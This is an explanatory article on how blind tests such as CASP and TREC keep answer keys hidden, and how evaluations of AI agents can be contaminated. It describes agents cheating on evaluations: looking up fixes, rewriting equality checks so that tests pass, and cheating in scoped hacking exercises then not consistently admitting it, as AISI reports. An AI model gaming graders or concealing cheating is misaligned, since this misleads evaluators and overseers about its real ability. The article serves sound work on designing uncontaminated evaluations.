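# Blind test servers and what they teach about keeping evaluations of AI agents uncontaminated

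## What a blind test is and how answers leak

In a blind test, the entrants cannot see the correct answers while they work. Researchers have tested computer programs this way since the early 1990s. TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began in 1992. CASP, in which research groups predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has taken place every two years since 1994. Machine-learning researchers later set up websites that automatically score entries against answers the public cannot read. All of these tests hide the answers so that a high score reflects skill at the problem, because an entrant who already has the answers can score well without it.

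A benchmark is a set of problems with a fixed scoring method, so that people can compare different systems. The test set is the group of problems that count towards the score. The answer key is whatever the scorer checks a submission against. It may be a list of correct labels for photographs, the measured positions of the atoms in a protein or, for a programming task, unit tests, which are short programs that run the submitted code and check what it returns. A held-out set consists of test items that stay out of a model's training data. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for keeping one, which is to measure how the model handles problems that are new to it. Contamination is any route by which information from the answer key reaches the system under test, so that its score overstates its ability.

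The systems under test are now often agents, which are language models that work in steps with tools such as web search, a browser or a command line. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model reasons about what it has so far, takes an action such as a search, and reads the result before it reasons again. Hamin and Edelman describe an agent evaluation as a test of whether a model can solve problems such as debugging software in this kind of loop. They wrote their post, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models.

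### Who is blind to what

Blindness can apply to the entrant, the organiser or the judge. Every blind test needs a blind entrant, who cannot see the answer key. A blind organiser does not have the key until the entrants have submitted their answers, so the organiser cannot leak it before then. CASP follows this stricter rule, and neither its organisers nor its assessors know the structures while the groups are predicting them. A blind judge does not know whose work they are judging. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes independent assessors who evaluate the predictions blindly, and CASP (2026) also bars assessors from competing in the parts of the experiment that they judge.

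The established contests and servers differ mainly in where they keep the answer key. CASP entrants model molecules whose experimental structures are not yet public. *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) describes how TREC participants search a document collection and send in their results, after which human assessors judge a sample of the documents. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, shows entrants their scores on one part of the test set (the public split) during the contest and ranks them at the end on another part (the private split). Some benchmark makers run their own evaluation servers. They publish the questions, keep the labels on their machines and send back only a score.

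| Regime | Where is the answer key while the entrant works? |
|---|---|
| CASP | In the laboratory that is determining the structure, unpublished and sometimes unfinished |
| TREC | Nowhere yet; assessors make it after the results come in |
| Kaggle | With the contest's hosts, who show scores on the public split and withhold those on the private split until the end |
| Label-hiding evaluation server | On the organisers' machine, which returns only a score |

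In all four, the entrant sends answers to the organiser. In a newer NIST programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, developers instead hand over the model, and NIST runs it in a sequestered environment on unreleased data. The main reason, according to NIST (2026), is to keep test data out of training. The programme is still small, having launched in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model. Answers can also reach entrants by routes other than training.

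### One bug, four routes

An invented example shows the others. An open-source calendar library has a function that adds one month to a date. Given 31 January, it returns 31 February, which does not exist. A user reports the bug, and in 2024 the maintainers repair it, so that the function returns the last day of the month instead. Some time later the makers of a benchmark copy the library as it stood before the repair, give an agent the bug report and ask for a fix. Their answer key is three unit tests. One month after 31 January 2023 must be 28 February, one month after 31 January 2024 must be 29 February, and one month after 31 March must be 30 April. They keep the tests private. (SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, also uses real past bugs from open-source software, though its tasks are public.)

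A model can learn the answer from its training data before the test begins. If that data includes the three unit tests, the model can recite what they require. Keeping the tests private prevents this, but the repaired library has been public since 2024, and a large collection of public code may well include it. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes four things that training data can contain about a test item: the item itself in any form, the source material behind it, the event that later settled it, and the general pattern it belongs to. For the calendar bug, the source material includes the user's report and the maintainers' repair. If the benchmark had posed the bug while it was still open, a model trained after the repair would have known the outcome. A model that has seen hundreds of similar date bugs may also produce the standard fix without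 working through this one. The paper concludes that a private test set protects only against exposure to the item itself.

Whole test sets do end up in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which are models not yet tuned to follow instructions, on questions from 20 benchmarks and let each model keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test sets, with their answers. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including the reference solutions and, in one case, a typo from the original. When every reproduced item was marked wrong, the model's average score fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last among the four. That correction is severe, since the model could perhaps have solved some of those items unaided. But the paper also undercounts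 leaks, because it counts only word-for-word copies.

The same researchers examined Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks whose grading tests are hidden from the agent. An automatic judge judged that Kimi-K3.1-Pro had stated rules from the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, and that its predecessor had done so on one. In a music task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the tests enforce but the instructions omit. A model might guess vocal ranges from a textbook, so an earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites, is stronger evidence of a leak. They edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 kept applying the old rule. In the calendar bug example, this would be like an agent still using 30 April when its instructions ask for 1 May.

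Scores reveal part of the key. Suppose the calendar benchmark's three tests run on an evaluation server that reports only how many a submission passes. The bug report does not specify whether one month after 31 January 2023 should be 28 February or, with the three surplus days carried over, 3 March. An entrant submits a version that carries the days over and gets zero out of three, then submits one that stops at the end of the month and gets three. The entrant now knows which convention the tests enforce without having seen them. Repeated over many submissions, this becomes adaptive overfitting, in which a system is fitted to a hidden test set through its scores. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of the shortcuts that agents take in machine-learning tasks, cites Dwork and colleagues for the analysis of this failure, in which information leaks through the evaluator rather than the data. Secrecy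 alone cannot prevent it, because the server has to use the key to compute every score.

An agent with web access can get the answer faster by looking it up during the test. It can copy the current version of the function from the calendar library's public repository and pass all three tests, even though the tests never left the organisers' machine. CAISI calls this solution contamination. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* defines it as solving a task with information that goes beyond both what the evaluators intended and what the realistic setting would offer. A programmer facing a new bug cannot copy the repair that somebody else will make next month. The definition excludes answers that a model learned in training, and solution contamination can occur even on a benchmark newer than the model.

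Han and colleagues introduced a narrower term, search-time contamination, for cases where an agent's web search returns the test question with its answer, or other material derived from the test. A copy of the calendar benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, would qualify, and so would a discussion page that shows the bug report next to the repair. If an agent instead finds the solution by installing the newest release of the library and reading the function there, only CAISI's broader term applies. Wang and colleagues grade search-time contamination by severity. In the mildest grade, the search results point to the benchmark, for example by name. In the next, a page reveals the question's wording or its source but not the answer, and in the worst, it also gives the answer. The vocabulary has not settled. *Glasseek* (2026), a guide to training and testing search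 agents, uses "external leakage" for answers retrieved from the web and "internal leakage" for answers memorised in training.

Cutting the network connection stops the lookup, and NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* announces that CAISI will run its coding evaluations fully offline. But an offline agent still has the test environment, meaning the files and programs on the machine where it works. A copy of a software project usually includes its version history, a record of every change. If the makers of the calendar benchmark copied the whole history and forgot to delete what came after the bug report, the agent can display the 2024 repair with one command. Leftover solution files and configuration files can also reveal an answer, as CAISI found on one of its own benchmarks. CAISI counts these cases as solution contamination too, but preventing them requires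 somebody to find and remove the leftover material before the test starts.

### Grader gaming

An agent can also get full marks on the calendar bug when no answer has leaked. Suppose it leaves the faulty function alone and changes the library so that any two dates count as equal. Each unit test then compares the date the function returns with the correct one, finds them equal and passes. This is grader gaming, which Hamin and Edelman define as exploiting a gap or misspecification in the automated scoring to earn a high score without fulfilling the "spirit" of the task. NIST locates the gap between what the evaluator wants and what the scorer measures, which here are a repaired bug and code that passes the unit tests.

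Angulo and colleagues separate the two problems by asking whether the agent's action changes what it knows about the answer or what the scorer does with an answer already fixed. Reading the repair in the version history changes what the agent knows, while redefining equality changes only what the scorer does, and it works on tests the agent has never seen. One run can contain both problems. An agent that came across the three unit tests could write code that returns the right result for those three dates and the wrong result for all others.

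The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Isolating the agent from the web and giving it a clean environment deals with leaked answers, but would not have caught the redefined equality. An extra test checking that two different dates are not equal would have caught it. NIST recommends extra tests that the agent does not know about, with different values, to expose code written for particular dates. It also recommends a set-up in which the agent cannot edit the files that the scorer uses.

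CAISI calls both problems evaluation cheating. It is concerned with whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. An agent that copies a bug fix from the web has cheated in this sense even if nobody told it to stay off the web, because its score no longer measures skill at fixing bugs.

### Why agents change the problem

In the older contests, the entrants were people. A group that enters CASP registers, describes its method if it wants recognition from the assessors, and may have to face its competitors at the conference. It could damage its reputation by using a structure that a friend in a laboratory passed on. The group also submits only a file of predicted coordinates, which cannot look anything up. An AI agent, however, is active throughout the test. It reads files, runs commands and, if it has network access, opens web pages, and any of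 these steps can turn up the answer or a way around the scorer.

Agents do not follow rules as reliably as those groups did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises with a defined scope and explicit prohibitions. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis attempted to cheat some of the time and did not consistently acknowledge it when asked. AISI reviews its transcripts by hand and knows of no successful cheating in its published results, and CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. But a few successes can matter on a hard benchmark where the leading systems have similar scores. Han and colleagues point out that a change of one percentage point can reorder the ranking on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions.

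Angulo and colleagues do not accept an instruction in the prompt as a safeguard, because it works only if the system under test obeys it. They also make the evaluator responsible for checking each run, since only the evaluator can do so. The makers of the calendar benchmark can make sure at release that their unit tests are not public, but they cannot know whether a later agent will find the repair, because that depends on the tools, files and network access it has in a particular run. For lookups on the web or in the test environment, the evidence is in the transcript, the record of the agent's steps.

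## CASP: testing on answers that are not yet public

CASP, like forecasting contests, tests on answers that nobody has published yet, so an agent cannot look them up. Its organisers ask laboratories for molecules whose structures will soon be public, collect predictions before the structures are released, and then compare the two. The answers need to stay secret for only a few weeks, rather than the years for which a permanent secret test set would have to be guarded. Each answer also stays with the laboratory that found it, so a leak usually spoils only one target.

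Entrants who rely on public sources are blind to a target's structure if predictions close before anyone makes the structure public. The organisers set the closing date, but they can influence the date of release only through the laboratory that donated the target. Another laboratory may be working on the same molecule without having promised them anything.

### From donated structure to score

Experimental researchers can offer a target through a web form, by email, or by ticking a box when they deposit a finished structure in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of measured structures. If they tick the box, the archive notifies CASP and withholds the structure, currently for eight weeks according to CASP's *Target Submission Instructions*. Donors who use the other routes must withhold it for at least four weeks. All donors must avoid preprints, conference abstracts and even pictures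 on web pages until predictions close, because a picture can show an entrant the overall shape even without coordinates.

In the early rounds many donors were still working on their structures, and some did not finish in time. This changed with CASP7 in 2006, according to *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007). By then nearly all targets came from structural genomics centres, which determine protein structures in large numbers. The largest of these centres solved their structures first and then put them on hold at the PDB. As a result, almost no targets were lost to unfinished work, but the answers were already in an archive while the entrants were predicting them.

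Once the organisers accept a target, they post its sequence, the order of the building blocks along the chain, on a public list. They also send it to the registered servers, programs that must answer without human help. In CASP17, the 2026 round, servers had 72 hours. Under CASP's *Registration Instructions*, "regular" groups usually have two weeks and may combine human knowledge and software however they like. A team may submit up to five structural models for each target, according to CASP's *Questions and Answers*. The organisers publish no scores until the season is over, so teams cannot use them to improve their answers by resubmitting.

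The organisers release complexes of several chains twice, first without the stoichiometry (the number of copies of each chain) and then with it. According to *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* (Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues, 2025), they introduced this in CASP16, the 2024 round, because biologists often do not know the composition of a complex in advance.

When the donors send in their coordinates, software compares them with the predictions. The best-known measure, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. The software lays each prediction over the measured structure and finds the largest share of residues (the building blocks of a protein) it can bring within 1 ångström, a ten-billionth of a metre, of their true positions. It repeats this for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and averages the four percentages. A prediction with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its residues within those distances scores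 70.

Rankings in CASP depend on more than scores. The CASP7 assessors for the hardest proteins used GDT_TS to shortlist models, then inspected them by eye. *New tools and expanded data analysis capabilities* (Kryshtafovych, Prlic and colleagues, 2007) describes a filter that CASP7 introduced against physically impossible models. The filter rejected a human group's model if more than 5% of its residues were in severe clashes, with their central carbon atoms less than 1.9 ångströms apart. Both steps make grader gaming harder, because a model has to look like a possible protein as well as score well.

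CASP lets its assessors add new measures that they consider appropriate, but bans them from competing in the parts they judge. Without the ban, they could choose measures that suited their own methods. Owners of AI benchmarks can have the same conflict of interest. In CASP7 the organisers also hid the teams' identities until the assessors had presented their results to one another.

### Leaks and the two deadlines

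CASP6, in 2004, lost 11 targets to leaks. For CASP7, the organisers cut the prediction window for human groups to about three weeks so that it fitted inside a four-week hold at the PDB. CASP7 lost only four targets to leaks. Software tracked newly released structures and flagged matches to open targets. The organisers credit the shorter window for the improvement, while Moult and colleagues also credit the hold. Because the window and the hold worked together, it is impossible to tell from the totals how much each contributed.

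The organisers' emails from that summer survive in *Latest news from CASP7* (2006), a message-board thread started by a volunteer moderator called Ethan. On 16 June they cancelled target T0294 because another group had solved the same protein and published a paper describing its structure less than three weeks after the sequence went out. In July they cancelled T0377 after another centre had solved the structure and the PDB had released it. The donors were not at fault in either case. The organisers wrote that the T0294 paper had been brought to their attention, which suggests that they tracked the PDB but not journals.

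Some methods needed more than three weeks of computing, mainly on the most difficult targets. For these the organisers set a "soft" deadline at three weeks and a later "hard" one. A group could submit a model by the soft deadline and replace it before the hard one. If the structure leaked between the two dates, the assessors would consider only the models submitted by the soft deadline.

The organisers had to enforce this rule once, for T0295, which had a soft deadline of 12 June and a hard deadline of 15 June. The PDB released the structure early, so the organisers closed the target on 14 June and discarded every model that had arrived after the 12th, including those their system had already accepted. Without the soft deadline they would probably have lost the target. The earlier cut-off also excluded models from anyone who had noticed the release shortly before the organisers did.

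CASP7 lost 4 of 104 targets (3.8%) to leaks, with a typical window of three weeks. If leaks occur at a constant rate, the risk falls to roughly 2.6% for a two-week window and 0.4% for a two-day window. The real figures may be higher, since the organisers could count only the leaks they noticed.

Teams running servers had an extra 24 hours after the 48-hour window to correct technical errors. This gave them a different opportunity to bend the rules, and the organisers warned that they would reject a prediction if they found evidence that someone had tried to manipulate the deadlines.

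### CASP16 and CASP17

In CASP16, 110 research groups used 200 methods on 101 targets from 56 donor groups. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) found in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that most predictions of single proteins were probably already so accurate that experimental uncertainty would hide any further improvement. But almost all RNA predictions were poor unless a related structure was already known.

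The organisers of CASP17 therefore looked for harder targets. In its call to laboratories, CASP said that, as a rule of thumb, a molecule is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, can produce a good model of it. The organisers planned to release 50 to 100 targets. In early June 2026, partway through the season, CASP (2026) counted 269 registered groups, of which 195 were expert groups and 74 were servers.

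The organisers also planned shorter windows for nucleic acids (RNA and DNA), because laboratories can now determine some of their structures very quickly. CASP's *Target List* (2026) has 66 entries that contain nucleic acids, and 27 of them closed to all entrants after two days. Most of the others stayed open for about two weeks. Even a two-day window would have been too long for M1370, a complex of RNA and protein, which the organisers released on 4 June and cancelled on 5 June because another group's structure had come out.

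The results came out around 30 November, at the time of the CASP17 conference in Rome. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among the candidate structures. The article does not mention AI agents as entrants, so it is not evidence of how well they would do.

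CASP's registration rules have no separate class for agents. An agent could enter as a server if it worked unaided and answered within 72 hours. It could also work inside an expert group, but then its contribution would be hard to separate from the people's. CASP normally allows the same people only one regular group and one server, and it can disqualify extra entries that do not differ in method. These limits would matter more for agents, since a laboratory can easily run many slightly different copies of one.

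### Related structures, preprints and borrowed models

An unpublished target can still be easy, because proteins with similar sequences tend to have similar shapes. If the PDB already contains the structure of a close relative, an entrant can use it as a template and adjust it. CASP allows this because working biologists do the same. But a high score on such a target may reflect skill at finding and adapting a known structure more than the ability to predict a new one.

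CASP7 dealt with this by assessing template-based and template-free targets separately. Its assessors also compared each prediction with what an entrant could have obtained from the single closest known structure. For most targets the best prediction was more accurate, though often only slightly. This comparison carries over well to agents, because simply retrieving a similar known answer earns no credit.

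Templates can also reveal information that the organisers have withheld. In CASP16, some targets were released without their stoichiometry, the number of copies of each subunit in the complex. Many groups worked it out correctly for about 70% of these targets without breaking any rule, usually from related complexes whose stoichiometry was already public.

A preprint that appears during the window is a clearer breach, because *r* comes before *c*. The organisers can cancel the target, as they did with T0294, or keep only the predictions that arrived before a safe date, as they did with T0295. The second option saves some of the data, but it works only if enough groups submitted early and somebody notices the preprint.

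Other entrants' predictions are a different kind of help. In CASP7 the organisers posted the servers' models on their website once the server window had closed, and human groups usually started from them. CASP16 went further by offering entrants AlphaFold models from a group called MassiveFold after the normal prediction stage, typically 8,040 for each of many targets. The organisers wanted to see whether entrants could improve on these models or pick out the best ones.

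Borrowing server models is not contamination in the strict sense, because the models contain nothing from the measured structure, but it changes what the score measures. A group that downloads ten server models and submits the best has shown that it can choose well. In CASP16, the large sets of models generally did not improve the best results, but they did help some of the less successful groups. The server class is therefore a better test of an agent's own ability, because submissions close before the organisers release the other servers' models.

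### What an agent with live search would find

CASP's rules would allow an agent with web access throughout a three-week window to collect related structures from the PDB, published experiments on the same molecule and the models that the servers had produced. The target list would give it good search terms, since many entries name the molecule and one includes its identifier in a protein database. The agent might also find better software, which the rules allow it to use. AlphaFold 3 came out during CASP16, and *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* found that many groups integrated it effectively.

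The agent might also find the answer. The PDB releases new structures every week, so three releases would fall within the window. CASP tracks them and would probably cancel a target whose structure appeared there. A preprint, thesis or conference poster from another laboratory is a greater danger, because the organisers may not see it. An agent could search for these every day for every open target, which few people would do, and the coordinates it submitted would not show where it had found the structure.

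A methods abstract might not reveal this, but a transcript of the searches could. The organisers could also make *c* earlier, since an agent may not need weeks to prepare a model. An agent that had to answer within hours of a target's release would have little time to benefit from a later leak, though it could still find anything that was public when the target was released.

Old CASP targets do not offer the same protection. Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, gave CASP16 targets to 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and did not let them use other neural networks. The best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to sequence and structure databases and 24.1 without it. With the databases, the agents nearly matched AlphaFold 3 on targets with close templates, but averaged less than half its score on targets for which a search found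 no template.

The drop shows how much the agents depended on known structures. But CASP16 ended in 2024 and many of its answers are now public, so a current model may have been trained on some of them. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, argues that recall explains much of the recent success of general-purpose models with proteins. Using versions of the databases from before the structures were released would prevent direct lookups but would not remove what a model had already learned.

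### CAMEO: a blind test every week

CAMEO, short for Continuous Automated Model EvaluatiOn, applies the same principle without waiting for donors. The PDB publishes the sequences of forthcoming structures shortly before the structures. CAMEO sends these sequences to prediction servers and scores their predictions against the structures once they appear. The paper *CAMEO* describes this process, which runs automatically every week, and presents it as a complement to CASP.

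CAMEO's short window leaves little time for a new leak, and developers do not have to wait two years to test a new model. But CAMEO has less control over its targets. It depends on whatever the PDB is about to release, while CASP's organisers can ask laboratories for difficult molecules and ask them to keep the structures private. A research group may describe a structure in a preprint before the PDB releases the coordinates, and an agent with web access could find it. CAMEO's format is therefore better suited to offline agents.

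### The price of fresh answers

CASP depends on laboratories to donate structures that are not yet public. They donated about 1,300 targets over its first sixteen rounds, an average of roughly 80 per round. A donor has to keep a finished structure secret for weeks, and a competitor may publish the same one in the meantime, as happened with T0294. In return, CASP invites donors to co-author papers in the journal issue that reports the results. The supply of useful targets also shrinks as methods improve, because a structure that AlphaFold 3 predicts well is no longer much of a test. The organisers say that their narrower focus has made good sets of targets harder to obtain.

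The small number of targets limits what the results can prove. CASP16 had only eight targets in which an antibody or a nanobody (a smaller relative) binds to another molecule. The leading group did poorly on three of them. If the other five count as successes, its success rate is 62.5%, with a standard error of about 17 percentage points. Eight targets are too few to distinguish reliably between that method and one that succeeds half the time. More targets would help, but the organisers cannot create them at will.

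Once the structures are public, the organisers also cannot be sure that the same test would be blind for a later model. A developer who releases a model just after one round has to wait about two years for the next, which is a long time in AI.

CASP also depends on grants. In July 2025 *Science* reported that the competition was close to ending because its funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was running out. CASP17 went ahead the following year, and its website lists an NIH institute, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, as its sponsor.

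## TREC: making the answer key after the answers are in

A CASP target can leak because some laboratory already has its structure. TREC, NIST's yearly test of search systems, reduces the risk of a leak by making nearly all of its answer key after the entrants have finished. According to TREC, every participant gets the same documents and questions, which TREC calls topics, and returns a list of documents for each topic, ranked from most to least promising. Assessors decide which documents are relevant only after they receive these lists. TREC's *Call for Participation* (2026) schedules most submissions for June to August, and judgments and scores for around 30 September.

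The order also saves money. No assessor can read a million documents for each topic, so NIST uses the entrants' lists to choose which documents to read. NIST's *shared data and community evaluations* presents this as an exchange in which NIST pays for the labelling and the participants' results show which parts of the data to label.

### How pooling works

The method is called pooling, and Sparck Jones and van Rijsbergen proposed it in 1975. TREC calls one system's complete set of ranked lists a run. For each topic, following the definition that Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) give in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, the organisers:

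1. take the top *k* documents from each run;
2. merge them and remove duplicates, which gives the pool;
3. have an assessor judge every document in the pool;
4. treat every document outside the pool as not relevant.

Suppose that three systems return these lists for one topic, and that *k* = 3.

| Rank | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d1 | d2 | d7 |
| 2 | d2 | d5 | d2 |
| 3 | d3 | d1 | d8 |
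| 4 | d4 | d6 | d9 |

The pool contains six documents: d1, d2, d3, d5, d7 and d8. The assessor reads them and finds d1, d2, d7 and d8 relevant. A and B each have two relevant documents in their top three, for a precision of 2/3, while C has three, for a precision of 3/3. Nobody reads d4, d6 or d9. If d9 is relevant, a later system that ranks it first will get no credit for it.

Real pools are deeper, often with *k* = 100, but still cover very little of the collection. For each topic in a collection built in 2005, assessors judged an average of 756 of the 1,033,461 documents, or less than 0.1%. *Building Reusable Test Collections* (Voorhees, 2020) shows the pool sorted by document number, so the order doesn't show the assessor which system found a document or how highly that system ranked it.

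### Nothing to steal yet

Someone who broke into NIST before the deadline would find the topics and perhaps some notes, but no list of relevant documents. For RAGTIME, a TREC track in which systems write reports from news in several languages, assessors looked for useful documents while drafting the topics. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of 30 documents per language. Notes on these documents would help a cheat, but would cover only part of what the assessors later judged.

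An entrant can influence which documents the assessors read, since its top *k* go into the pool, but not how they judge those documents. A team could more easily cheat by picking documents by hand and labeling the run "automatic" instead of "manual", because participants run their systems on their own machines and label the runs themselves.

TREC's publicity rules make this less rewarding. Every participant has to sign an agreement that prohibits press releases to national or international media and advertisements that use TREC results. Participants may not compare themselves with other named teams on individual tests, and any comparison between systems needs a test of statistical significance. TREC may exclude organisations from future rounds if they break the rules. It also warns that its results are unsuitable for comparing products, because some companies enter research prototypes and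 some teams deliberately weaken one part of a system to study another.

The stated purpose of these rules is to keep the conference "pre-competitive" and protect its reputation. How much cheating they have prevented is unknown, but they remove most of the commercial value of coming first. An academic incentive remains, because TREC publishes every result under the name of the organisation that submitted it, and researchers cite the scores in papers. The agreement would change more for AI companies, because they could not advertise a new model with its TREC score.

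### Is the key fair to systems that come later?

Voorhees calls a test collection fair if it is unbiased towards the systems that helped build it, and reusable if it is also unbiased towards systems that did not. Evaluating an agent released after the pool has closed requires a reusable collection.

Zobel (1998) tested this on early TREC collections. For each run, he removed from the answer key the relevant documents that only that run had contributed, as if its team had not taken part, and rescored the run. In the example above, removing System C's unique documents, d7 and d8, would lower its precision from 3/3 to 1/3 and move it from first place to last. In the real collections, the effect was small. According to Buckley and colleagues, scores changed by an average of 0.5% for TREC-5 and 2.2% for TREC-3.

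Other researchers later used a stricter version that removes the documents that only one group contributed, because a group's own runs tend to overlap. Scores changed by an average of 0.8% for the TREC-8 news collection and 1.1% for the TREC-9 web collection. Using a different assessor can change scores by as much, so researchers considered these collections reusable. Scores changed more for some cross-language collections, with averages of 6.3% and 8.0%.

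Zobel also found that pooling misses many relevant documents. Rankings can still be fair if the missing documents are spread evenly across systems. According to TREC's summary of his finding, they roughly were, though they were spread very unevenly across topics. Pool depth also mattered, as collection quality fell substantially at a depth of 10 but not at 50.

The leave-out test can mislead when all the systems work in a similar way. Few documents are then unique to any of them, so the test shows little change even when they all miss the same material. This could easily happen with agents that rely on the same few language models.

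Buckley and colleagues found such a gap through one unusual entry. In 2005, TREC reused 50 old topics with AQUAINT, a new collection of about a million news articles, and pooled the top 55 documents from 50 runs. Chris Buckley's company, Sabir Research, built its queries from the 250 terms most common in documents already judged relevant to the same topics in an older collection. Its run scored only slightly above the median, with a mean average precision (MAP) of 0.266. MAP runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system ranks relevant documents near the top. But of the 2,750 documents the run added to the pools, about 405 were relevant and had come from no other run, an unprecedented share for TREC's main collections. Without those documents in the answer key, Sabir's score would have been 0.202, about a quarter lower.

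The other systems relied more heavily than Sabir's on the words in the topic titles. On average, a title word appeared in about 60% of the documents they retrieved, but in only 39% of those Sabir retrieved. The larger a collection is, the more documents contain the title words, and these fill the top of every list and crowd out relevant documents that use other vocabulary. On average, a title word appeared in 72% of the documents judged relevant in AQUAINT, compared with 59% for the same topics in the older, smaller collection. The figure was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of the 50 topics.

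The problem is probably worse in two TREC collections of 25 million web pages, where title words remained common even at rank 1,000. The leave-out test gave a reassuringly small average change of 3.9% for the newer collection, which Buckley and colleagues attribute to the runs' shared reliance on title words. They call their evidence of bias in these collections circumstantial.

This bias can only lower a new method's score, since the scoring counts unjudged relevant documents as not relevant. Researchers can therefore usually trust a finding that a new method beats an old one, but not a finding that it is no better. A search agent that rewords its query many times may well find relevant documents that the original systems missed, and its score would then understate its ability.

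Assessors can look further down the rankings of runs that are doing well. In a simulation of one such method, move-to-front pooling, assessors would have found 79% of the relevant documents in the official pool while judging only 48% of the irrelevant ones. But Voorhees showed that a related method could be unfair when the judging budget was small. For one topic with 324 known relevant documents, a single run had 98 of them in its top 100. The method kept returning to that run, and a third of the relevant documents the method selected came from it. Voorhees concludes that the aim should be an unbiased set of relevant documents, even if it is smaller.

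### From ranked lists to reports

In several recent tracks, systems write an answer instead of returning a list. In the 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) track, systems received 105 topics of two or three sentences each. One was about the social impact of sport, including athletes' pay, inclusion and business. Systems had to answer in at most 400 words and cite passages for their sentences. They could use any search method, but their evidence had to come from one fixed collection so that the assessors could read the same text.

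*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how assessors and language models then built the key. They divided each topic into smaller questions and graded passages from 0 to 4, mainly by how many of these questions a passage answered. From the relevant passages they wrote "nuggets", short statements of fact that an answer might contain, and marked the essential ones. The main score is the share of essential nuggets that an answer fully supports. Assessors also checked whether the first passage cited for each sentence supported that sentence.

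In the fully manual scoring, the best run covered 39% of the essential nuggets. An agentic system from North Carolina State University's Laboratory for Analytic Sciences came second with 37%. The assessors had time for only 22 of the 105 topics, so small differences between systems mean little.

RAGTIME adapts pooling to reports by using their citations. Its 2025 pools combined the top three documents cited for each sentence with the top three from each list in a supporting search task. Assessors read these documents and, for 34 of the 61 report requests, wrote questions that a good report should answer, an average of 16 per request. The organisers also needed 25,032 judgments on whether a cited document supported a sentence, but an error in distributing the work left 7,961 of them undone. GPT-5 Mini made the missing judgments. On a sample of pairs that people had judged, it had a precision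 and recall of about 0.81.

A pooled key is harder to reuse for reports than for search results. When a later search system retrieves a document that somebody has already judged, a program can look up the judgment. But a later report consists of new sentences, so a person or a model has to compare each of them with the nuggets and the cited documents. In its call for 2027 tracks, TREC (2026) says that automatic assessment is necessary for research on generated text but still a research topic "rather than accepted practice".

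### Language models as assessors

Human judgments are slow and expensive. Ian Soboroff, who chairs TREC's programme committee, estimates in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) that a typical track needs six contractors for two to four weeks. *UMBRELA* (2024) presents a free tool that uses a language model to grade how relevant passages are to a query. The tool reproduces a method from Microsoft's Bing search engine.

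The best evidence for such tools comes from TREC's 2024 RAG track. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared NIST's manual process with three alternatives that used UMBRELA to different extents. Across 77 runs from 19 teams, UMBRELA's judgments alone ranked the systems in nearly the same order as human judgments did. The researchers concluded that the tool could replace manual judging for comparing whole runs, although the human assessors were stricter.

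A generous judge can change a ranking only if it raises some systems' scores more than others', as happened in the 2025 results. When GPT-4.1 replaced human assessors in matching nuggets to answers, with the nuggets unchanged, all 20 manually scored runs did better. The agentic system rose from 37% to 50% and overtook the previous leader, which rose from 39% to 48%.

*NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, also found that language models were too generous when judging relevance. It considers their judgments usable for comparing systems on measures that depend on where relevant documents appear in the list, but inadequate for measures that count the relevant documents in the top ten.

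Soboroff advises against generating relevance judgments simply by prompting a model, though he accepts that models can help in other ways. One reason for caution is that a model's judgments limit how good a system the test can measure. If a search system recognises relevance better than the judging model does, it loses points wherever the two disagree.

A high correlation with human rankings can hide this. Researchers usually report Kendall's τ, which takes the number of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that including systems of widely varying quality inflates τ. Suppose a judge ranks 60 systems correctly, except that it puts the top ten in random order.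 Only 45 of the 1,770 pairs lie within the top ten, and on average the judge gets half of them wrong. Its τ would be about 0.97, even though it could not tell the best systems apart.

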